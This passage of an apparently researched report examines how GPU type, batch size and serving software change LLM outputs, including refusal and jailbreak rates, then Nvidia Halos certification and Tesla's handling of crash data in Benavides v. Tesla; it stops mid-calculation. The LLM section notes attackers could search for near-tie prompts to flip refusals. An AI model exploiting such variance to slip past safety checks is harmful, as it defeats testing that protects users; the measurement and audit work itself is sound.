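Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared model output on three kinds of Nvidia GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. They ran three models with 3 to 8 billion weights at temperature zero. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100 percent of the problems.

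They also measured the gap between the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. A gap of $g$ nats means that the top token is $e^g$ times as likely as the runner-up. The gap was usually large, with a median of at least 4 nats, which makes the top token at least about 55 times as likely. But at about 1 percent of positions the gap was under 0.1 nats, so the top token was more likely by only roughly 10 percent or less.

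Moving to another chip changed the gap by a median of 0.063 nats in bf16. A rough calculation shows why that is enough. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below $x$ is about $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. Only half of the changes narrow the gap, so the chance that a given token changes is about $p = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the change. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.063$, $p$ is about 0.003. Over an answer of $L$ tokens, the chance of at least one change is

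$$1 - (1 - p)^L,$$

which comes to about 96 percent for 1,000 tokens. Cooper and colleagues' fuller version of this calculation typically predicted about one and a half times the rate they measured, which is good agreement for such a simple model.

Yuan and colleagues report two runs of a model with the same question and weights. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The lead in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 nats between the two words' scores, which is the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers from 16 to 32. For scores in that range, a single rounding step is enough to turn a lead of six percentage points into a tie.

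### How much benchmark scores move

Answers with different wording can reach the same result, so scores vary less than text does. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across those set-ups at temperature zero, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a mathematics contest, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

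| Model | AIME'24, bf16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The often-quoted 9.15-point deviation comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the deviation amounts to less than three problems. On the larger benchmark, the same model varied by about one point. Averaging also reduces the deviation, which fell to 0.37 points on AIME'24 when Yuan and colleagues let this model choose tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts per problem. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so have more chances to diverge. The length of their bf16 answers to the same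 contest question varied by more than 9,000 tokens.

Batch size can change a model's output even when the chip stays the same. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. In an explanation that Willison (2025) quotes, the company attributes the differences to batch size, which can change a kernel's sums. Batch size varies with demand, so users can't control it. The company expects the same effect on CPUs and TPUs.

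Serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, can have a larger effect than any of these. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five such programs with a reference implementation, holding the weights, prompts, number format, batch size and GPU constant. On 1,319 school mathematics questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ranged from 61.9 to 78.5 percent, a spread of 16.6 points. The lowest score came from Ollama, whose answers differed from the reference on more than a quarter of the questions. Without Ollama the spread was about 5 points, and the Qwen3 models varied by less than half a point on the same questions.

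Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to optimisations and partly to default settings that alter the tokens' scores before the program picks one, so rounding doesn't explain all of them. Anyone who knew about such a setting could correct it. But Pape and colleagues surveyed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which serving software they used, so readers can't tell which published results these settings affected.

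Cooper and colleagues traced some of the divergence they measured between chips to the prompt. The standard prompt template for one of their models inserts today's date, so when their tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts on different chips. This alone raised the measured divergence by as much as 37.6 percentage points. They then fixed the date and repeated the tests.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Nvidia hardware. One exception is *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which also covers Huawei's Ascend 910. The models tested are also small, with no more than about 30 billion weights in the studies by Yuan, Pape and Cooper. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the leading commercial models because the experiments require access to the weights.

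### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Few studies measure safety behaviour directly. Pape and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. The model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points when only the serving software changed, which would be enough to change the conclusion of many safety tests. However, this is one result for one model, and the same model had the largest swings in mathematics, so it may be unusually fragile.

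The most detailed evidence is about batch size and comes from a workshop paper by one independent researcher, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). Kadadekar gave three small models the same prompts under different batch conditions and compared the results automatically. The label changed on 0.51 percent of the safety prompts and 0.14 percent of the ordinary questions, which seemed to show that refusals were especially sensitive to batch conditions.

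He reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16 percent. In most of the others, the model had phrased its refusal differently and the scoring program had misclassified it. In a larger test on 15 models, answers to safety prompts were no more likely to change than answers to ordinary ones. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent depending on the model, and the models whose wording changed most often also had the most frequent changes in refusals. In this test, 159 answers went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way.

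Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch affect refusals. He found no overall effect, but the test could detect only effects of 4.7 points or more, and he could confirm in only 22 percent of cases that the requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 changes that occurred, 28 were in the unsafe direction. With so few cases, this is weak evidence of a problem, but I would not treat the overall result as evidence of safety.

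### Whether the differences are too small to matter

Effects of this size are mostly irrelevant to safety when rounding is the only cause. Rounding changes a decision only where the model's top options were almost equally likely, and many services choose tokens partly at random anyway. If a model is about as likely to begin a harmful answer as a refusal, it is unsafe on every chip, and a tester who runs each prompt many times will find that out.

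The reply is weaker for large services. At Kadadekar's corrected rate, a million prompts like his would produce about 1,600 changed decisions, some in the unsafe direction. An attacker could also search for near-ties as Chen and colleagues did, though sending the same prompt again is usually easier. Investigations also become harder, because an investigator who reruns a prompt and gets a harmless answer can't tell whether the report of a harmful one was false or the batch was different.

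The argument about near-ties also doesn't apply to serving software with different default settings, or to a faulty compiler. An 8.9-point difference in vulnerability to jailbreaks is not small. A safety test of the weights is therefore poor evidence about any single answer, but decent evidence of how often the deployed system will refuse if the serving software and number format match those in the test and the compiler works.

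### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to reduce rounding errors is to calculate in 32 bits. When Yuan and colleagues compared their 12 set-ups on MATH500, more than 90 percent of one model's answers diverged in bf16, but only 2.2 percent did in 32 bits. However, 32-bit arithmetic doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan's team proposes a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It uses 34 percent less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverge. Extra precision does not rule out changes, because near-ties become rarer only in proportion to the size of the gap. Ten times the precision gives a tenth as many changes, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that no precision is completely safe.

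Deterministic kernels fix the order of the additions instead. Thinking Machines Lab published a set that gives the same result for any batch size but runs about 20 percent slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on these kernels. The slowdown may be shrinking. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the deterministic kernels of its V4 models. Kadadekar tried such kernels on 55 prompts whose labels had appeared to change. The labels of 22 prompts changed again with standard kernels, and none changed with deterministic ones.

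Kernels of this kind still give different results on different types of chip. Cooper and colleagues wrote a set that makes the main matrix multiplications identical to the last bit on all three of their GPUs, but they had to give up the speed of the tensor cores, because Nvidia does not document how these round and the details change between generations. Their version is 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is a slow baseline. They left the attention calculation on standard kernels, and this still changed one token in 381,426 on one benchmark. A deterministic kernel can also be faulty and give the same wrong answer every time.

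Testing on the production platform covers rounding, default settings and at least the more frequent compiler faults. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch setting that users will get, and including ordinary questions for comparison. The tests have to be repeated on every platform and after every significant update to the compiler or libraries. Outside testers can send prompts to the live service, but they usually can't see the batch size or the software version, so they may not know when their results are out of date.

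An auditor can also re-run a sample of the service's past answers on independent hardware and compare the results. *TensorCommitments* (2026) says re-running every answer would be too expensive, but *DiFR* relies on a systematic problem showing up in a random sample. If 1 percent of answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. For a fault that affects one answer in 10,000, the auditor needs a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance. The auditor also needs the weights and the users' prompts, which a company may have good reasons to withhold.

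A dishonest company could blame any mismatch on innocent rounding differences. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants rival countries to be able to check each other's AI work, argues that this excuse is avoidable. He ran unmodified serving software on various Nvidia GPUs. When he fixed the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the batch size and the way the work was split across chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions came from kernels that add partial results in whatever order they finish, which he found only in some models with weights compressed to integers. Most of the information needed to reproduce a run stays constant while a service operates, so the company would only have to record the batch size as it goes, which is one extra number for each pass through the model.

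In his experiments, minor firmware differences had no effect on the results, but major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. An auditor with limited time should probably check library updates before firmware updates, at least for rounding differences.

The independent hardware does not have to be an Nvidia chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts the exact bits that four types of Nvidia GPU produce. He tested it mostly on separate parts of a small model, Qwen3 4B, but also ran one complete pass through the model. He needed published reverse engineering of the tensor cores and a 4-gigabyte table of one circuit's outputs for every possible 32-bit input. Outsiders may have to repeat some of this work for each new generation of chips unless Nvidia publishes the details.

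An exact match shows that the company ran the configuration it claimed, but not that the configuration works, because an auditor who reproduces the company's compiler and kernels bit for bit also reproduces their faults. Finding a compiler fault requires a comparison with different software, like the one Anthropic made between a TPU and a CPU. In that kind of comparison, the auditor has to accept small differences and decide how large a difference is suspicious.

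## Nvidia Halos: one company supplies the car's computer, the driving model and the inspection

In March 2025, Nvidia launched Halos, a full-stack safety platform for self-driving cars. It includes the car's computer, its operating system, a model that does the driving and tools for testing that model in simulation. Nvidia also runs a laboratory that inspects how other companies have built these parts into their products. Unlike Tesla, which keeps its driving stack for its own cars, Nvidia supplies other companies, which need evidence to show their regulators. Carmakers have long had to vouch for parts they did not design and cannot fully inspect, and they have written detailed standards for doing so.

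Those customers don't have to take everything Nvidia offers. In October 2026 Nvidia announced that Volvo Cars would use its hardware, operating system and driving software. Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division, by contrast, presented a van that uses Nvidia's hardware but offers a choice of driving systems.

### What Halos contains

The car's computer uses an Nvidia chip, either Orin or its successor Thor. Part of the chip exists only to check the rest. In IGX Thor, the industrial version, a "safety island" with its own power, clock and connections receives error reports from the main processors. The chip also tests its own circuits and memory for faults that have not yet caused trouble. Nvidia lists over 22,000 safety mechanisms in a technical article, but mentioned "hundreds" in its 2025 launch announcement. The two figures probably refer to different things. Neither is very informative,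 because the relevant measure in the standards is the share of dangerous faults that the mechanisms catch.

Halos Core, the successor to Nvidia's DriveOS, is the operating system. It uses a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated compartments, to keep a failure elsewhere from reaching the vehicle's controls. According to Nvidia, Halos Core also includes safety-certified support for CUDA and TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained models. The main car safety standard, ISO 26262, requires developers to consider how a compiler or other tool could introduce an error and whether it would be detected. Services that run language models have no equivalent standard in general use.

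Alpamayo, a family of open models, does the driving. It works end to end, meaning that one model turns sensor data directly into a planned path. A brief by Nvidia (2025) shows such a model running beside a modular stack, which has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Guardrails check the end-to-end plan for anomalies and uncertainty, and the car switches to a fallback plan if the check fails. AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* describes the monitoring functions in Halos OS as rule-based, so an engineer can at least read the rules.

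Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls these checks independent. They don't rely on the learned model's decisions, which helps when the model makes a strange one. But if the model and the checks depend on the same type of chip and the same compiler, one fault could affect both. A second identical computer protects against one of them breaking, but it would share any design mistake. Safety engineers look for such shared causes using dependent failure analysis, which Nvidia lists among its methods.

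In October 2026 Nvidia added Halos SAFE, a set of tools and procedures for collecting evidence about a driving system. It combines simulation, software and hardware tests, road tests and monitoring of cars in service. Developers define each scenario by measurable conditions and pass criteria, so they can repeat a test and trace its result. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* notes that Halos SAFE is neither a certification nor a guarantee that a car is safe. Nvidia also makes simulation software. A carmaker that tested Nvidia's driving model only with that software would risk missing anything that both handle badly. The partners in Halos SAFE include other simulation and testing companies, which reduces this risk for carmakers who use them.

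Nvidia extended Halos to robots in June 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The robot version uses IGX Thor, Halos Core and a device that connects sensors to the computer. Nvidia also offers an open-source design that uses cameras on factory walls to slow or stop robots near people. The first user is Agility, whose humanoid robot Digit works in warehouses and factories. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*, Agility is adding IGX Thor and Halos Core to its own system for detecting people, and will have Nvidia's lab inspect Digit before seeking final certification elsewhere.

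Nvidia argues that a foundation proven in cars can be extended to robots without being rebuilt. This is reasonable for the chip's error detection, but much less so for the response to an error. A car can usually brake to a stop, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody.

### Certifying a chip before anyone has designed the car

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers list what could go wrong in the car and rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding.

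A chip error that is harmless in the radio may be deadly in the steering, so a chip's safety depends on the car. But the chip maker sells to many carmakers and often finishes its design before they start theirs. ISO 26262 therefore allows a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about how customers will use the component, develops it to meet requirements based on those assumptions, and lists the assumptions in a safety manual. The carmaker then has to show that they hold in its car, or change something until they do. The forum post *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262* describes Orin's assessment in these terms.

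Consider a fault that makes a car steer sideways. ISO 26262 calls the time a car can tolerate a fault before it becomes dangerous the fault-tolerant time interval. Detection and reaction must both fit within it:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} \le t_{\text{tolerable}}.$$

Suppose the chip maker promises detection within 0.1 seconds and assumes that a backup controller will take over within another 0.4 seconds. It has also assumed that the car can tolerate the fault for at least 0.5 seconds. (These numbers are invented. Nvidia provides its note on using IGX in safety systems only under a non-disclosure agreement.)

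Let the fault push the car sideways with acceleration $a$ for a time $t$ before the backup takes over. By then the car has moved $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ and is still drifting. If the backup steers back equally hard, it needs another $t$ to stop the drift, and the car moves another $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$. The total is

$$d = at^2.$$

With $a = 2$ metres per second squared and $t = 0.5$ seconds, the car moves half a metre. If it has 0.8 metres on each side, it stays in its lane. But in roadworks, where it may have only 0.3 metres, it crosses the line. It stays inside only if $t \le \sqrt{0.3/2} \approx 0.387$ seconds, which leaves the backup less than 0.29 seconds instead of 0.4.

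The chip is the same on both roads, and its certificate remains valid. The carmaker has to notice the problem and install a faster backup, reduce speed in roadworks or keep the system switched off there. A certified component can therefore end up in an unsafe car even if the certifier made no mistake.

### What changes for AI components

A vision model can miss a pedestrian in fog even when it is running as designed on a chip with no faults. ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, mostly doesn't cover this kind of failure. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough at its task. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI.

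Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers turn the car's safety goals into measurable requirements for the model, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians in given light. They treat training and test data as parts of the product, with their own requirements and checks. They then use the evidence to argue that the model meets its requirements, and keep checking after release whether it still does. The document does not set an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard.

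Assumptions of use are harder to write for a driving model than for a chip. A chip maker can state a detection time in milliseconds. The supplier of a driving model would have to describe all the roads, weather, camera positions and behaviour of other drivers for which its tests are valid, and nobody could list them all. Bolt plans a robotaxi service with Nvidia's software, which the two companies will adapt to European roads. The adaptation is sensible, but evidence from American roads covers only part of what the adapted system will meet.

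### What TÜV SÜD certified and what ANAB accredited

Nvidia's marketing often lists certificates, assessments and accreditations together, although they support quite different claims, so the table separates them. The rows about TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, two German testing companies, rely on accounts by Nvidia and GamesBeat. The last two rows rely on public records from the certifying and accrediting bodies.

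| Subject | Outside body | What it did | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core development processes | TÜV SÜD | Certified the process | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| Cybersecurity engineering | TÜV SÜD | Certified the process | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| DriveOS 6.0 | TÜV SÜD | Certified the product | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| Halos Core | TÜV SÜD | Certified the product | ISO 26262 |
| Orin chip | TÜV SÜD | Assessed concept and product | ISO 26262, ASIL D for systematic faults, ASIL B for random faults |
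| Orin board, and the system of chip and board | TÜV SÜD | Assessed the concept only | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| DRIVE AV driving software | TÜV Rheinland | Assessed its safety | UN requirements for complex electronics |
| DRIVE OS virtualization software | TrustCB | Certified the product's security | Common Criteria, EAL4+ |
| Halos inspection lab | ANAB | Accredited the lab | ISO/IEC 17020, Type C |

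A process certificate is evidence that engineers work as the standard requires, but it does not establish that a particular chip is sound. Nvidia's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* announced this certificate in 2023, well before Halos existed. A concept assessment examines the plan for a product, so the entries for the Orin board and system are weaker than the one for the chip. In January 2025 Nvidia described DriveOS 6.0 as conforming to ASIL D "pending certification release", and its later safety report says that TÜV SÜD has certified it. The list contains no TÜV SÜD certificate for Alpamayo.

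The two levels for Orin cover different causes of failure. Systematic faults are design mistakes, and random faults come from causes such as ageing and radiation. For random faults, the standard's target at level D is that at most 1 percent of the failure rate of safety-related hardware comes from faults that can lead directly to the hazard without a safety mechanism catching them. At level B the target is 10 percent. A carmaker can still reach level D for the whole car by adding a sufficiently independent second channel, but describing the chip only as "ASIL D" would be misleading.

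Some details of the security certificate are public. TrustCB's *Certification Report* names the version of the virtualization software and the laboratory that evaluated it, SGS Brightsight. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* lists the certificate as valid from February 2026 to February 2031. Evaluation at this level includes source code for the security functions, so a third party has examined part of the closed software, though it was looking for weaknesses that attackers could use, not for driving errors.

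The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) is an American body that checks whether laboratories and inspectors are fit to do their work. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) covers Nvidia's lab from 2 January 2025 to 2 January 2027. It attests that the lab has the technical competence and management system required by ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. ANAB did not certify a chip, a car or a driving model. In its launch announcement, Nvidia said the accreditation was for an "inspection plan", a loose term for the list of inspections the lab is accredited to perform.

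ANAB classes the lab as a "Type C (second party) body", which means it belongs to an organisation involved in supplying or using the kind of item it inspects, and may also work for others. A Type C body must separate inspection from its other activities, and the same person may not both design and inspect an item. Type B is for separate departments that inspect only for their own organisation, and Type A is for independent third parties. Nvidia promises "independent inspection" on its current safety page. If this refers to the lab, it does not fit ANAB's classification.

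ANAB's list also specifies that the lab's staff inspect by reviewing documents. For most categories, they compare a partner's documents with Nvidia's own safety manuals and requirements, which follow standards such as ISO 26262. The exceptions are AI safety, where the lab applies ISO/PAS 8800 directly, and a set of UN vehicle regulations. The first list, issued in January 2025, covered only cars. That June, ANAB (2025) added industrial, robotic and agricultural machinery, a year before Nvidia launched Halos for robots.

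Nvidia's experts give a partner detailed checklists at the start, hold a series of audits and record the open points after each. They then issue a report and a certificate, and Nvidia calls the products that pass "Halos Certified". The name is unfortunate because ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, while bodies that certify products normally work under ISO/IEC 17065. A buyer could also easily take the name to mean that an outsider has approved the product.

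### Whether the inspector is independent enough

Nvidia sells the platform, writes the safety manuals and decides whether its partners have followed them. It earns money when their products reach the market, so it has a reason to be lenient, particularly with a carmaker that might buy hundreds of thousands of chips. It can also use inspection to attract companies to its platform. *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026) states this motive in its title. Nvidia's staff also lead the working group for IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems, which Nvidia's inspection lab uses for robots.

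The reply is that the lab inspects whether a partner has connected and used Nvidia's chip correctly, not the chip itself, and that the company that designed the chip is best placed to do this. Someone who knows Thor's error signals will notice a missing connection that a general assessor might overlook. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) emphasises that ANAB, an outside body, checks the lab's competence and impartiality. The final certificate for the car or robot still has to come from someone else. Nvidia also has a reason to be strict, since it would suffer badly from an accident that the public blamed on its platform.

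The reply seems mostly right about partners' mistakes. A small sensor maker that wants to sell to users of Nvidia's platform has reason to fear that Nvidia will be too strict. The arrangement is much weaker at catching Nvidia's own mistakes. If Nvidia's safety manual wrongly assumes that every car can tolerate a fault for half a second, an inspector who compares documents with the manual will pass a car that reacts in half a second, even if roadworks require a faster reaction. The inspector may well know enough to question the manual, but would have to tell colleagues that they made the mistake.

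Aviation has tried supplier-run inspection on a large scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to check much of their company's work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers. Under this system, no passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in 2020, described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds. The committee found no evidence that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and knew of this result had told the agency. In response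 to the crashes, Congress strengthened the FAA's control over these employees but kept delegation. This record supports both Nvidia's argument about suppliers' expertise and its critics' concern about suppliers checking their own assumptions. Nvidia's lab has a milder conflict of interest than Boeing's inspectors did, since it examines other companies' products. But ANAB is an accreditor and, unlike a regulator, cannot keep a car off the road.

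Much therefore depends on the outside certifiers who review products after the lab. TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and four other certification bodies recognise the lab as part of their certification process, according to GamesBeat. The lab saves time with little loss of safety if they use its report as a starting point and examine Nvidia's assumptions themselves. If they largely accept the report, a wrong assumption could pass from Nvidia's manual to the finished product without an outsider testing it. Certifiers could reduce this risk cheaply by re-inspecting a random sample of the products the lab passed.

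### Evidence on accidents and faults

The "safety track record" in Nvidia's launch announcement lists 15,000 engineering years, 10,000 hours on standards committees, 1,000 patents, 240 research papers and 30 certificates, but no accident or fault rates. By June 2026 the number of engineering years had grown to 18,600, while Nvidia's safety report gives "more than 1,500 engineer-years" for its automotive safety process. These totals may cover different kinds of work, but all the figures measure effort. They make it plausible that Halos is carefully engineered, but the claim that it makes cars or robots safer still rests only on Nvidia's word.

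The certificates and assessments are better evidence, because outsiders examined specific things, but none of them measures how often cars crash. Nvidia also told investors that its active safety stack is "five-star", referring to the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which rates particular cars in a fixed set of tests. A good rating is useful evidence of how well that car's emergency braking works, but little evidence of how safe a driverless robotaxi is.

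There has also been little to measure. Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that Nvidia's European partners were still developing and testing their self-driving projects in October 2026, and that none of the projects was running as a full commercial service.

Nvidia is right that test driving alone cannot fill the gap. Suppose the goal is fewer than one critical event in 10 million hours. If events occur at random at a rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the goal, a fleet needs

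$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx 3 \times 10^7 \text{ hours}$$

without a single event. A hundred test cars driving day and night would take 34 years. This is why Halos SAFE relies so heavily on simulation, and why the accuracy of the simulator matters so much.

Bolt plans a fleet of at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe using Nvidia's hardware. If each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would drive 30 million hours in 120 days. This could produce the first direct evidence of whether a car with Halos is as safe as its makers intend, provided that Bolt and Nvidia publish the events and the hours driven. However, passengers would be on board while the evidence accumulated, and a major update to the driving model would partly restart the count.

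## Tesla: the company that designs the system also holds the evidence

Tesla designs the car, the driving computer and the model that drives, and its servers receive the recordings after a crash. It has no partner that could keep separate records, whereas Volvo and Nvidia can each keep their own if a Volvo running Nvidia's driving software crashes. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2019, the victims' lawyers spent about a year and a half trying to get one of these recordings, which Tesla had held all along.

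### How far the integration goes

New Teslas have a computer called AI4, or Hardware 4, with two chips that Tesla designed and Samsung makes. The next chip, AI5, will come from both TSMC and Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Tesla AI5 chip reportedly completes tape-out for Samsung's Texas fab* that Samsung's version was ready for manufacture. AI5 won't go into cars soon. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on 22 November 2026 that it was for the company's Optimus robot and that AI4 was enough for "superhuman driving". Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* adds that cars with the older Hardware 3 can't drive unsupervised, although Tesla once led their owners to expect it.

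At a company event in 2022, Tesla engineers described a compiler and linker they wrote to fit the driving networks onto the car's chips. Tesla has published neither, so outsiders can't compare the compiled model with the same model on an ordinary CPU, as Anthropic did when it traced the TPU fault.

Version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most capable driver-assistance software, reached early testers in November 2026. UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*, which relays a report by the news site Electrek, describes a model with 3 billion parameters that generates the car's actions. A second model draws the surroundings on the screen and uses part of the second chip. Tesla originally included two identical chips so that one could take over from the other, but Musk's description suggests that they now share the work. Tesla has not said publicly whether one chip alone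 could still bring the car to a safe stop. A carmaker buying this computer from a supplier would expect the safety manual to include that information.

Training is the least integrated part. Tesla trains its models largely on Nvidia chips, and Musk cancelled Dojo, the company's own training chip, in August 2025. Tesla has since put a redesigned Dojo back on its roadmap but has not given its full specification. The training data comes largely from customers' cars, which send selected video and driving records to Tesla. On its second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Tesla told investors it was keeping robotaxis vertically integrated and not considering outside partners in the short term, according to the summary in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

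### The missing recording in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a mostly unlit two-lane road. He had turned on Autopilot, which combined cruise control with lane-keeping and limited the car to 45 mph on such roads. He overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

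After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. The company's system unpacks the file and indexes its contents by the computer's ID number and by trip. Tesla can then make an "augmented video" of what the car perceived, processed and commanded. The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, wanted that video and the data behind it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed.

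The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the data in May 2023. Tesla found camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot under either index, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no further data. In August the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Both sides inspected them in October. Tesla extracted more logs but still produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the entire snapshot from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

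FlowingData (2025) quotes a Washington Post account of a hacker known as greentheonly, who opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory in a Starbucks near Miami airport and found the key data within minutes, marked for deletion. The mark alone doesn't prove a cover-up. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that Autopilot computers at the time routinely uploaded crash data and then marked the local copy for deletion. Tesla was still left with the only copy that was safe from being overwritten.

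Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions in April 2025. Her findings differ from both sides' accounts.

| Question | Plaintiffs | Tesla | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Tesla have the snapshot? | Yes, from the start | Yes, it admitted after the recovery | Yes |
| Why did it not produce the snapshot? | It withheld it on purpose | It searched diligently and made a reasonable mistake | Negligence, with insufficient evidence of intent |
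| Did it try to destroy evidence? | Yes, on its servers and in the car's computer | It acted in good faith | Not persuaded of any deliberate attempt |
| What should follow? | Judgment against Tesla, or at least a finding that the product was defective | Payment of the plaintiffs' expenses | Payment of the related fees and costs |

Press accounts often go further than the judge did. Electrek (2025) presented the episode as a series of lies to the police and the plaintiffs. A later Electrek article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, says the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. That description fits a different case, in which a Florida state judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders to hand over test documents. CleanTechnica (2025) and Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash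 Case*, reported on that ruling, which is a serious finding against Tesla but concerns other evidence.

The finding of negligence alone is troubling, because Tesla's engineers designed the file, the upload and the index and still could not find the recording of a fatal crash on their own servers. If the highway patrol had scrapped the computers, probably no one would have corrected Tesla's sincere but false statement.

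### What the data showed and what the jury decided

By June 2025, neither side disputed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It did not brake or give an audible warning of them. Its collision warning and emergency braking could both operate at up to 90 mph, but neither activated. Autopilot showed a visual alert and shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

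The plaintiffs also claimed that the logs proved the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. A short calculation shows why the distance matters. At 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second, a car braking hard at 7 metres per second squared needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{27.7^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 55 \text{ metres}$$

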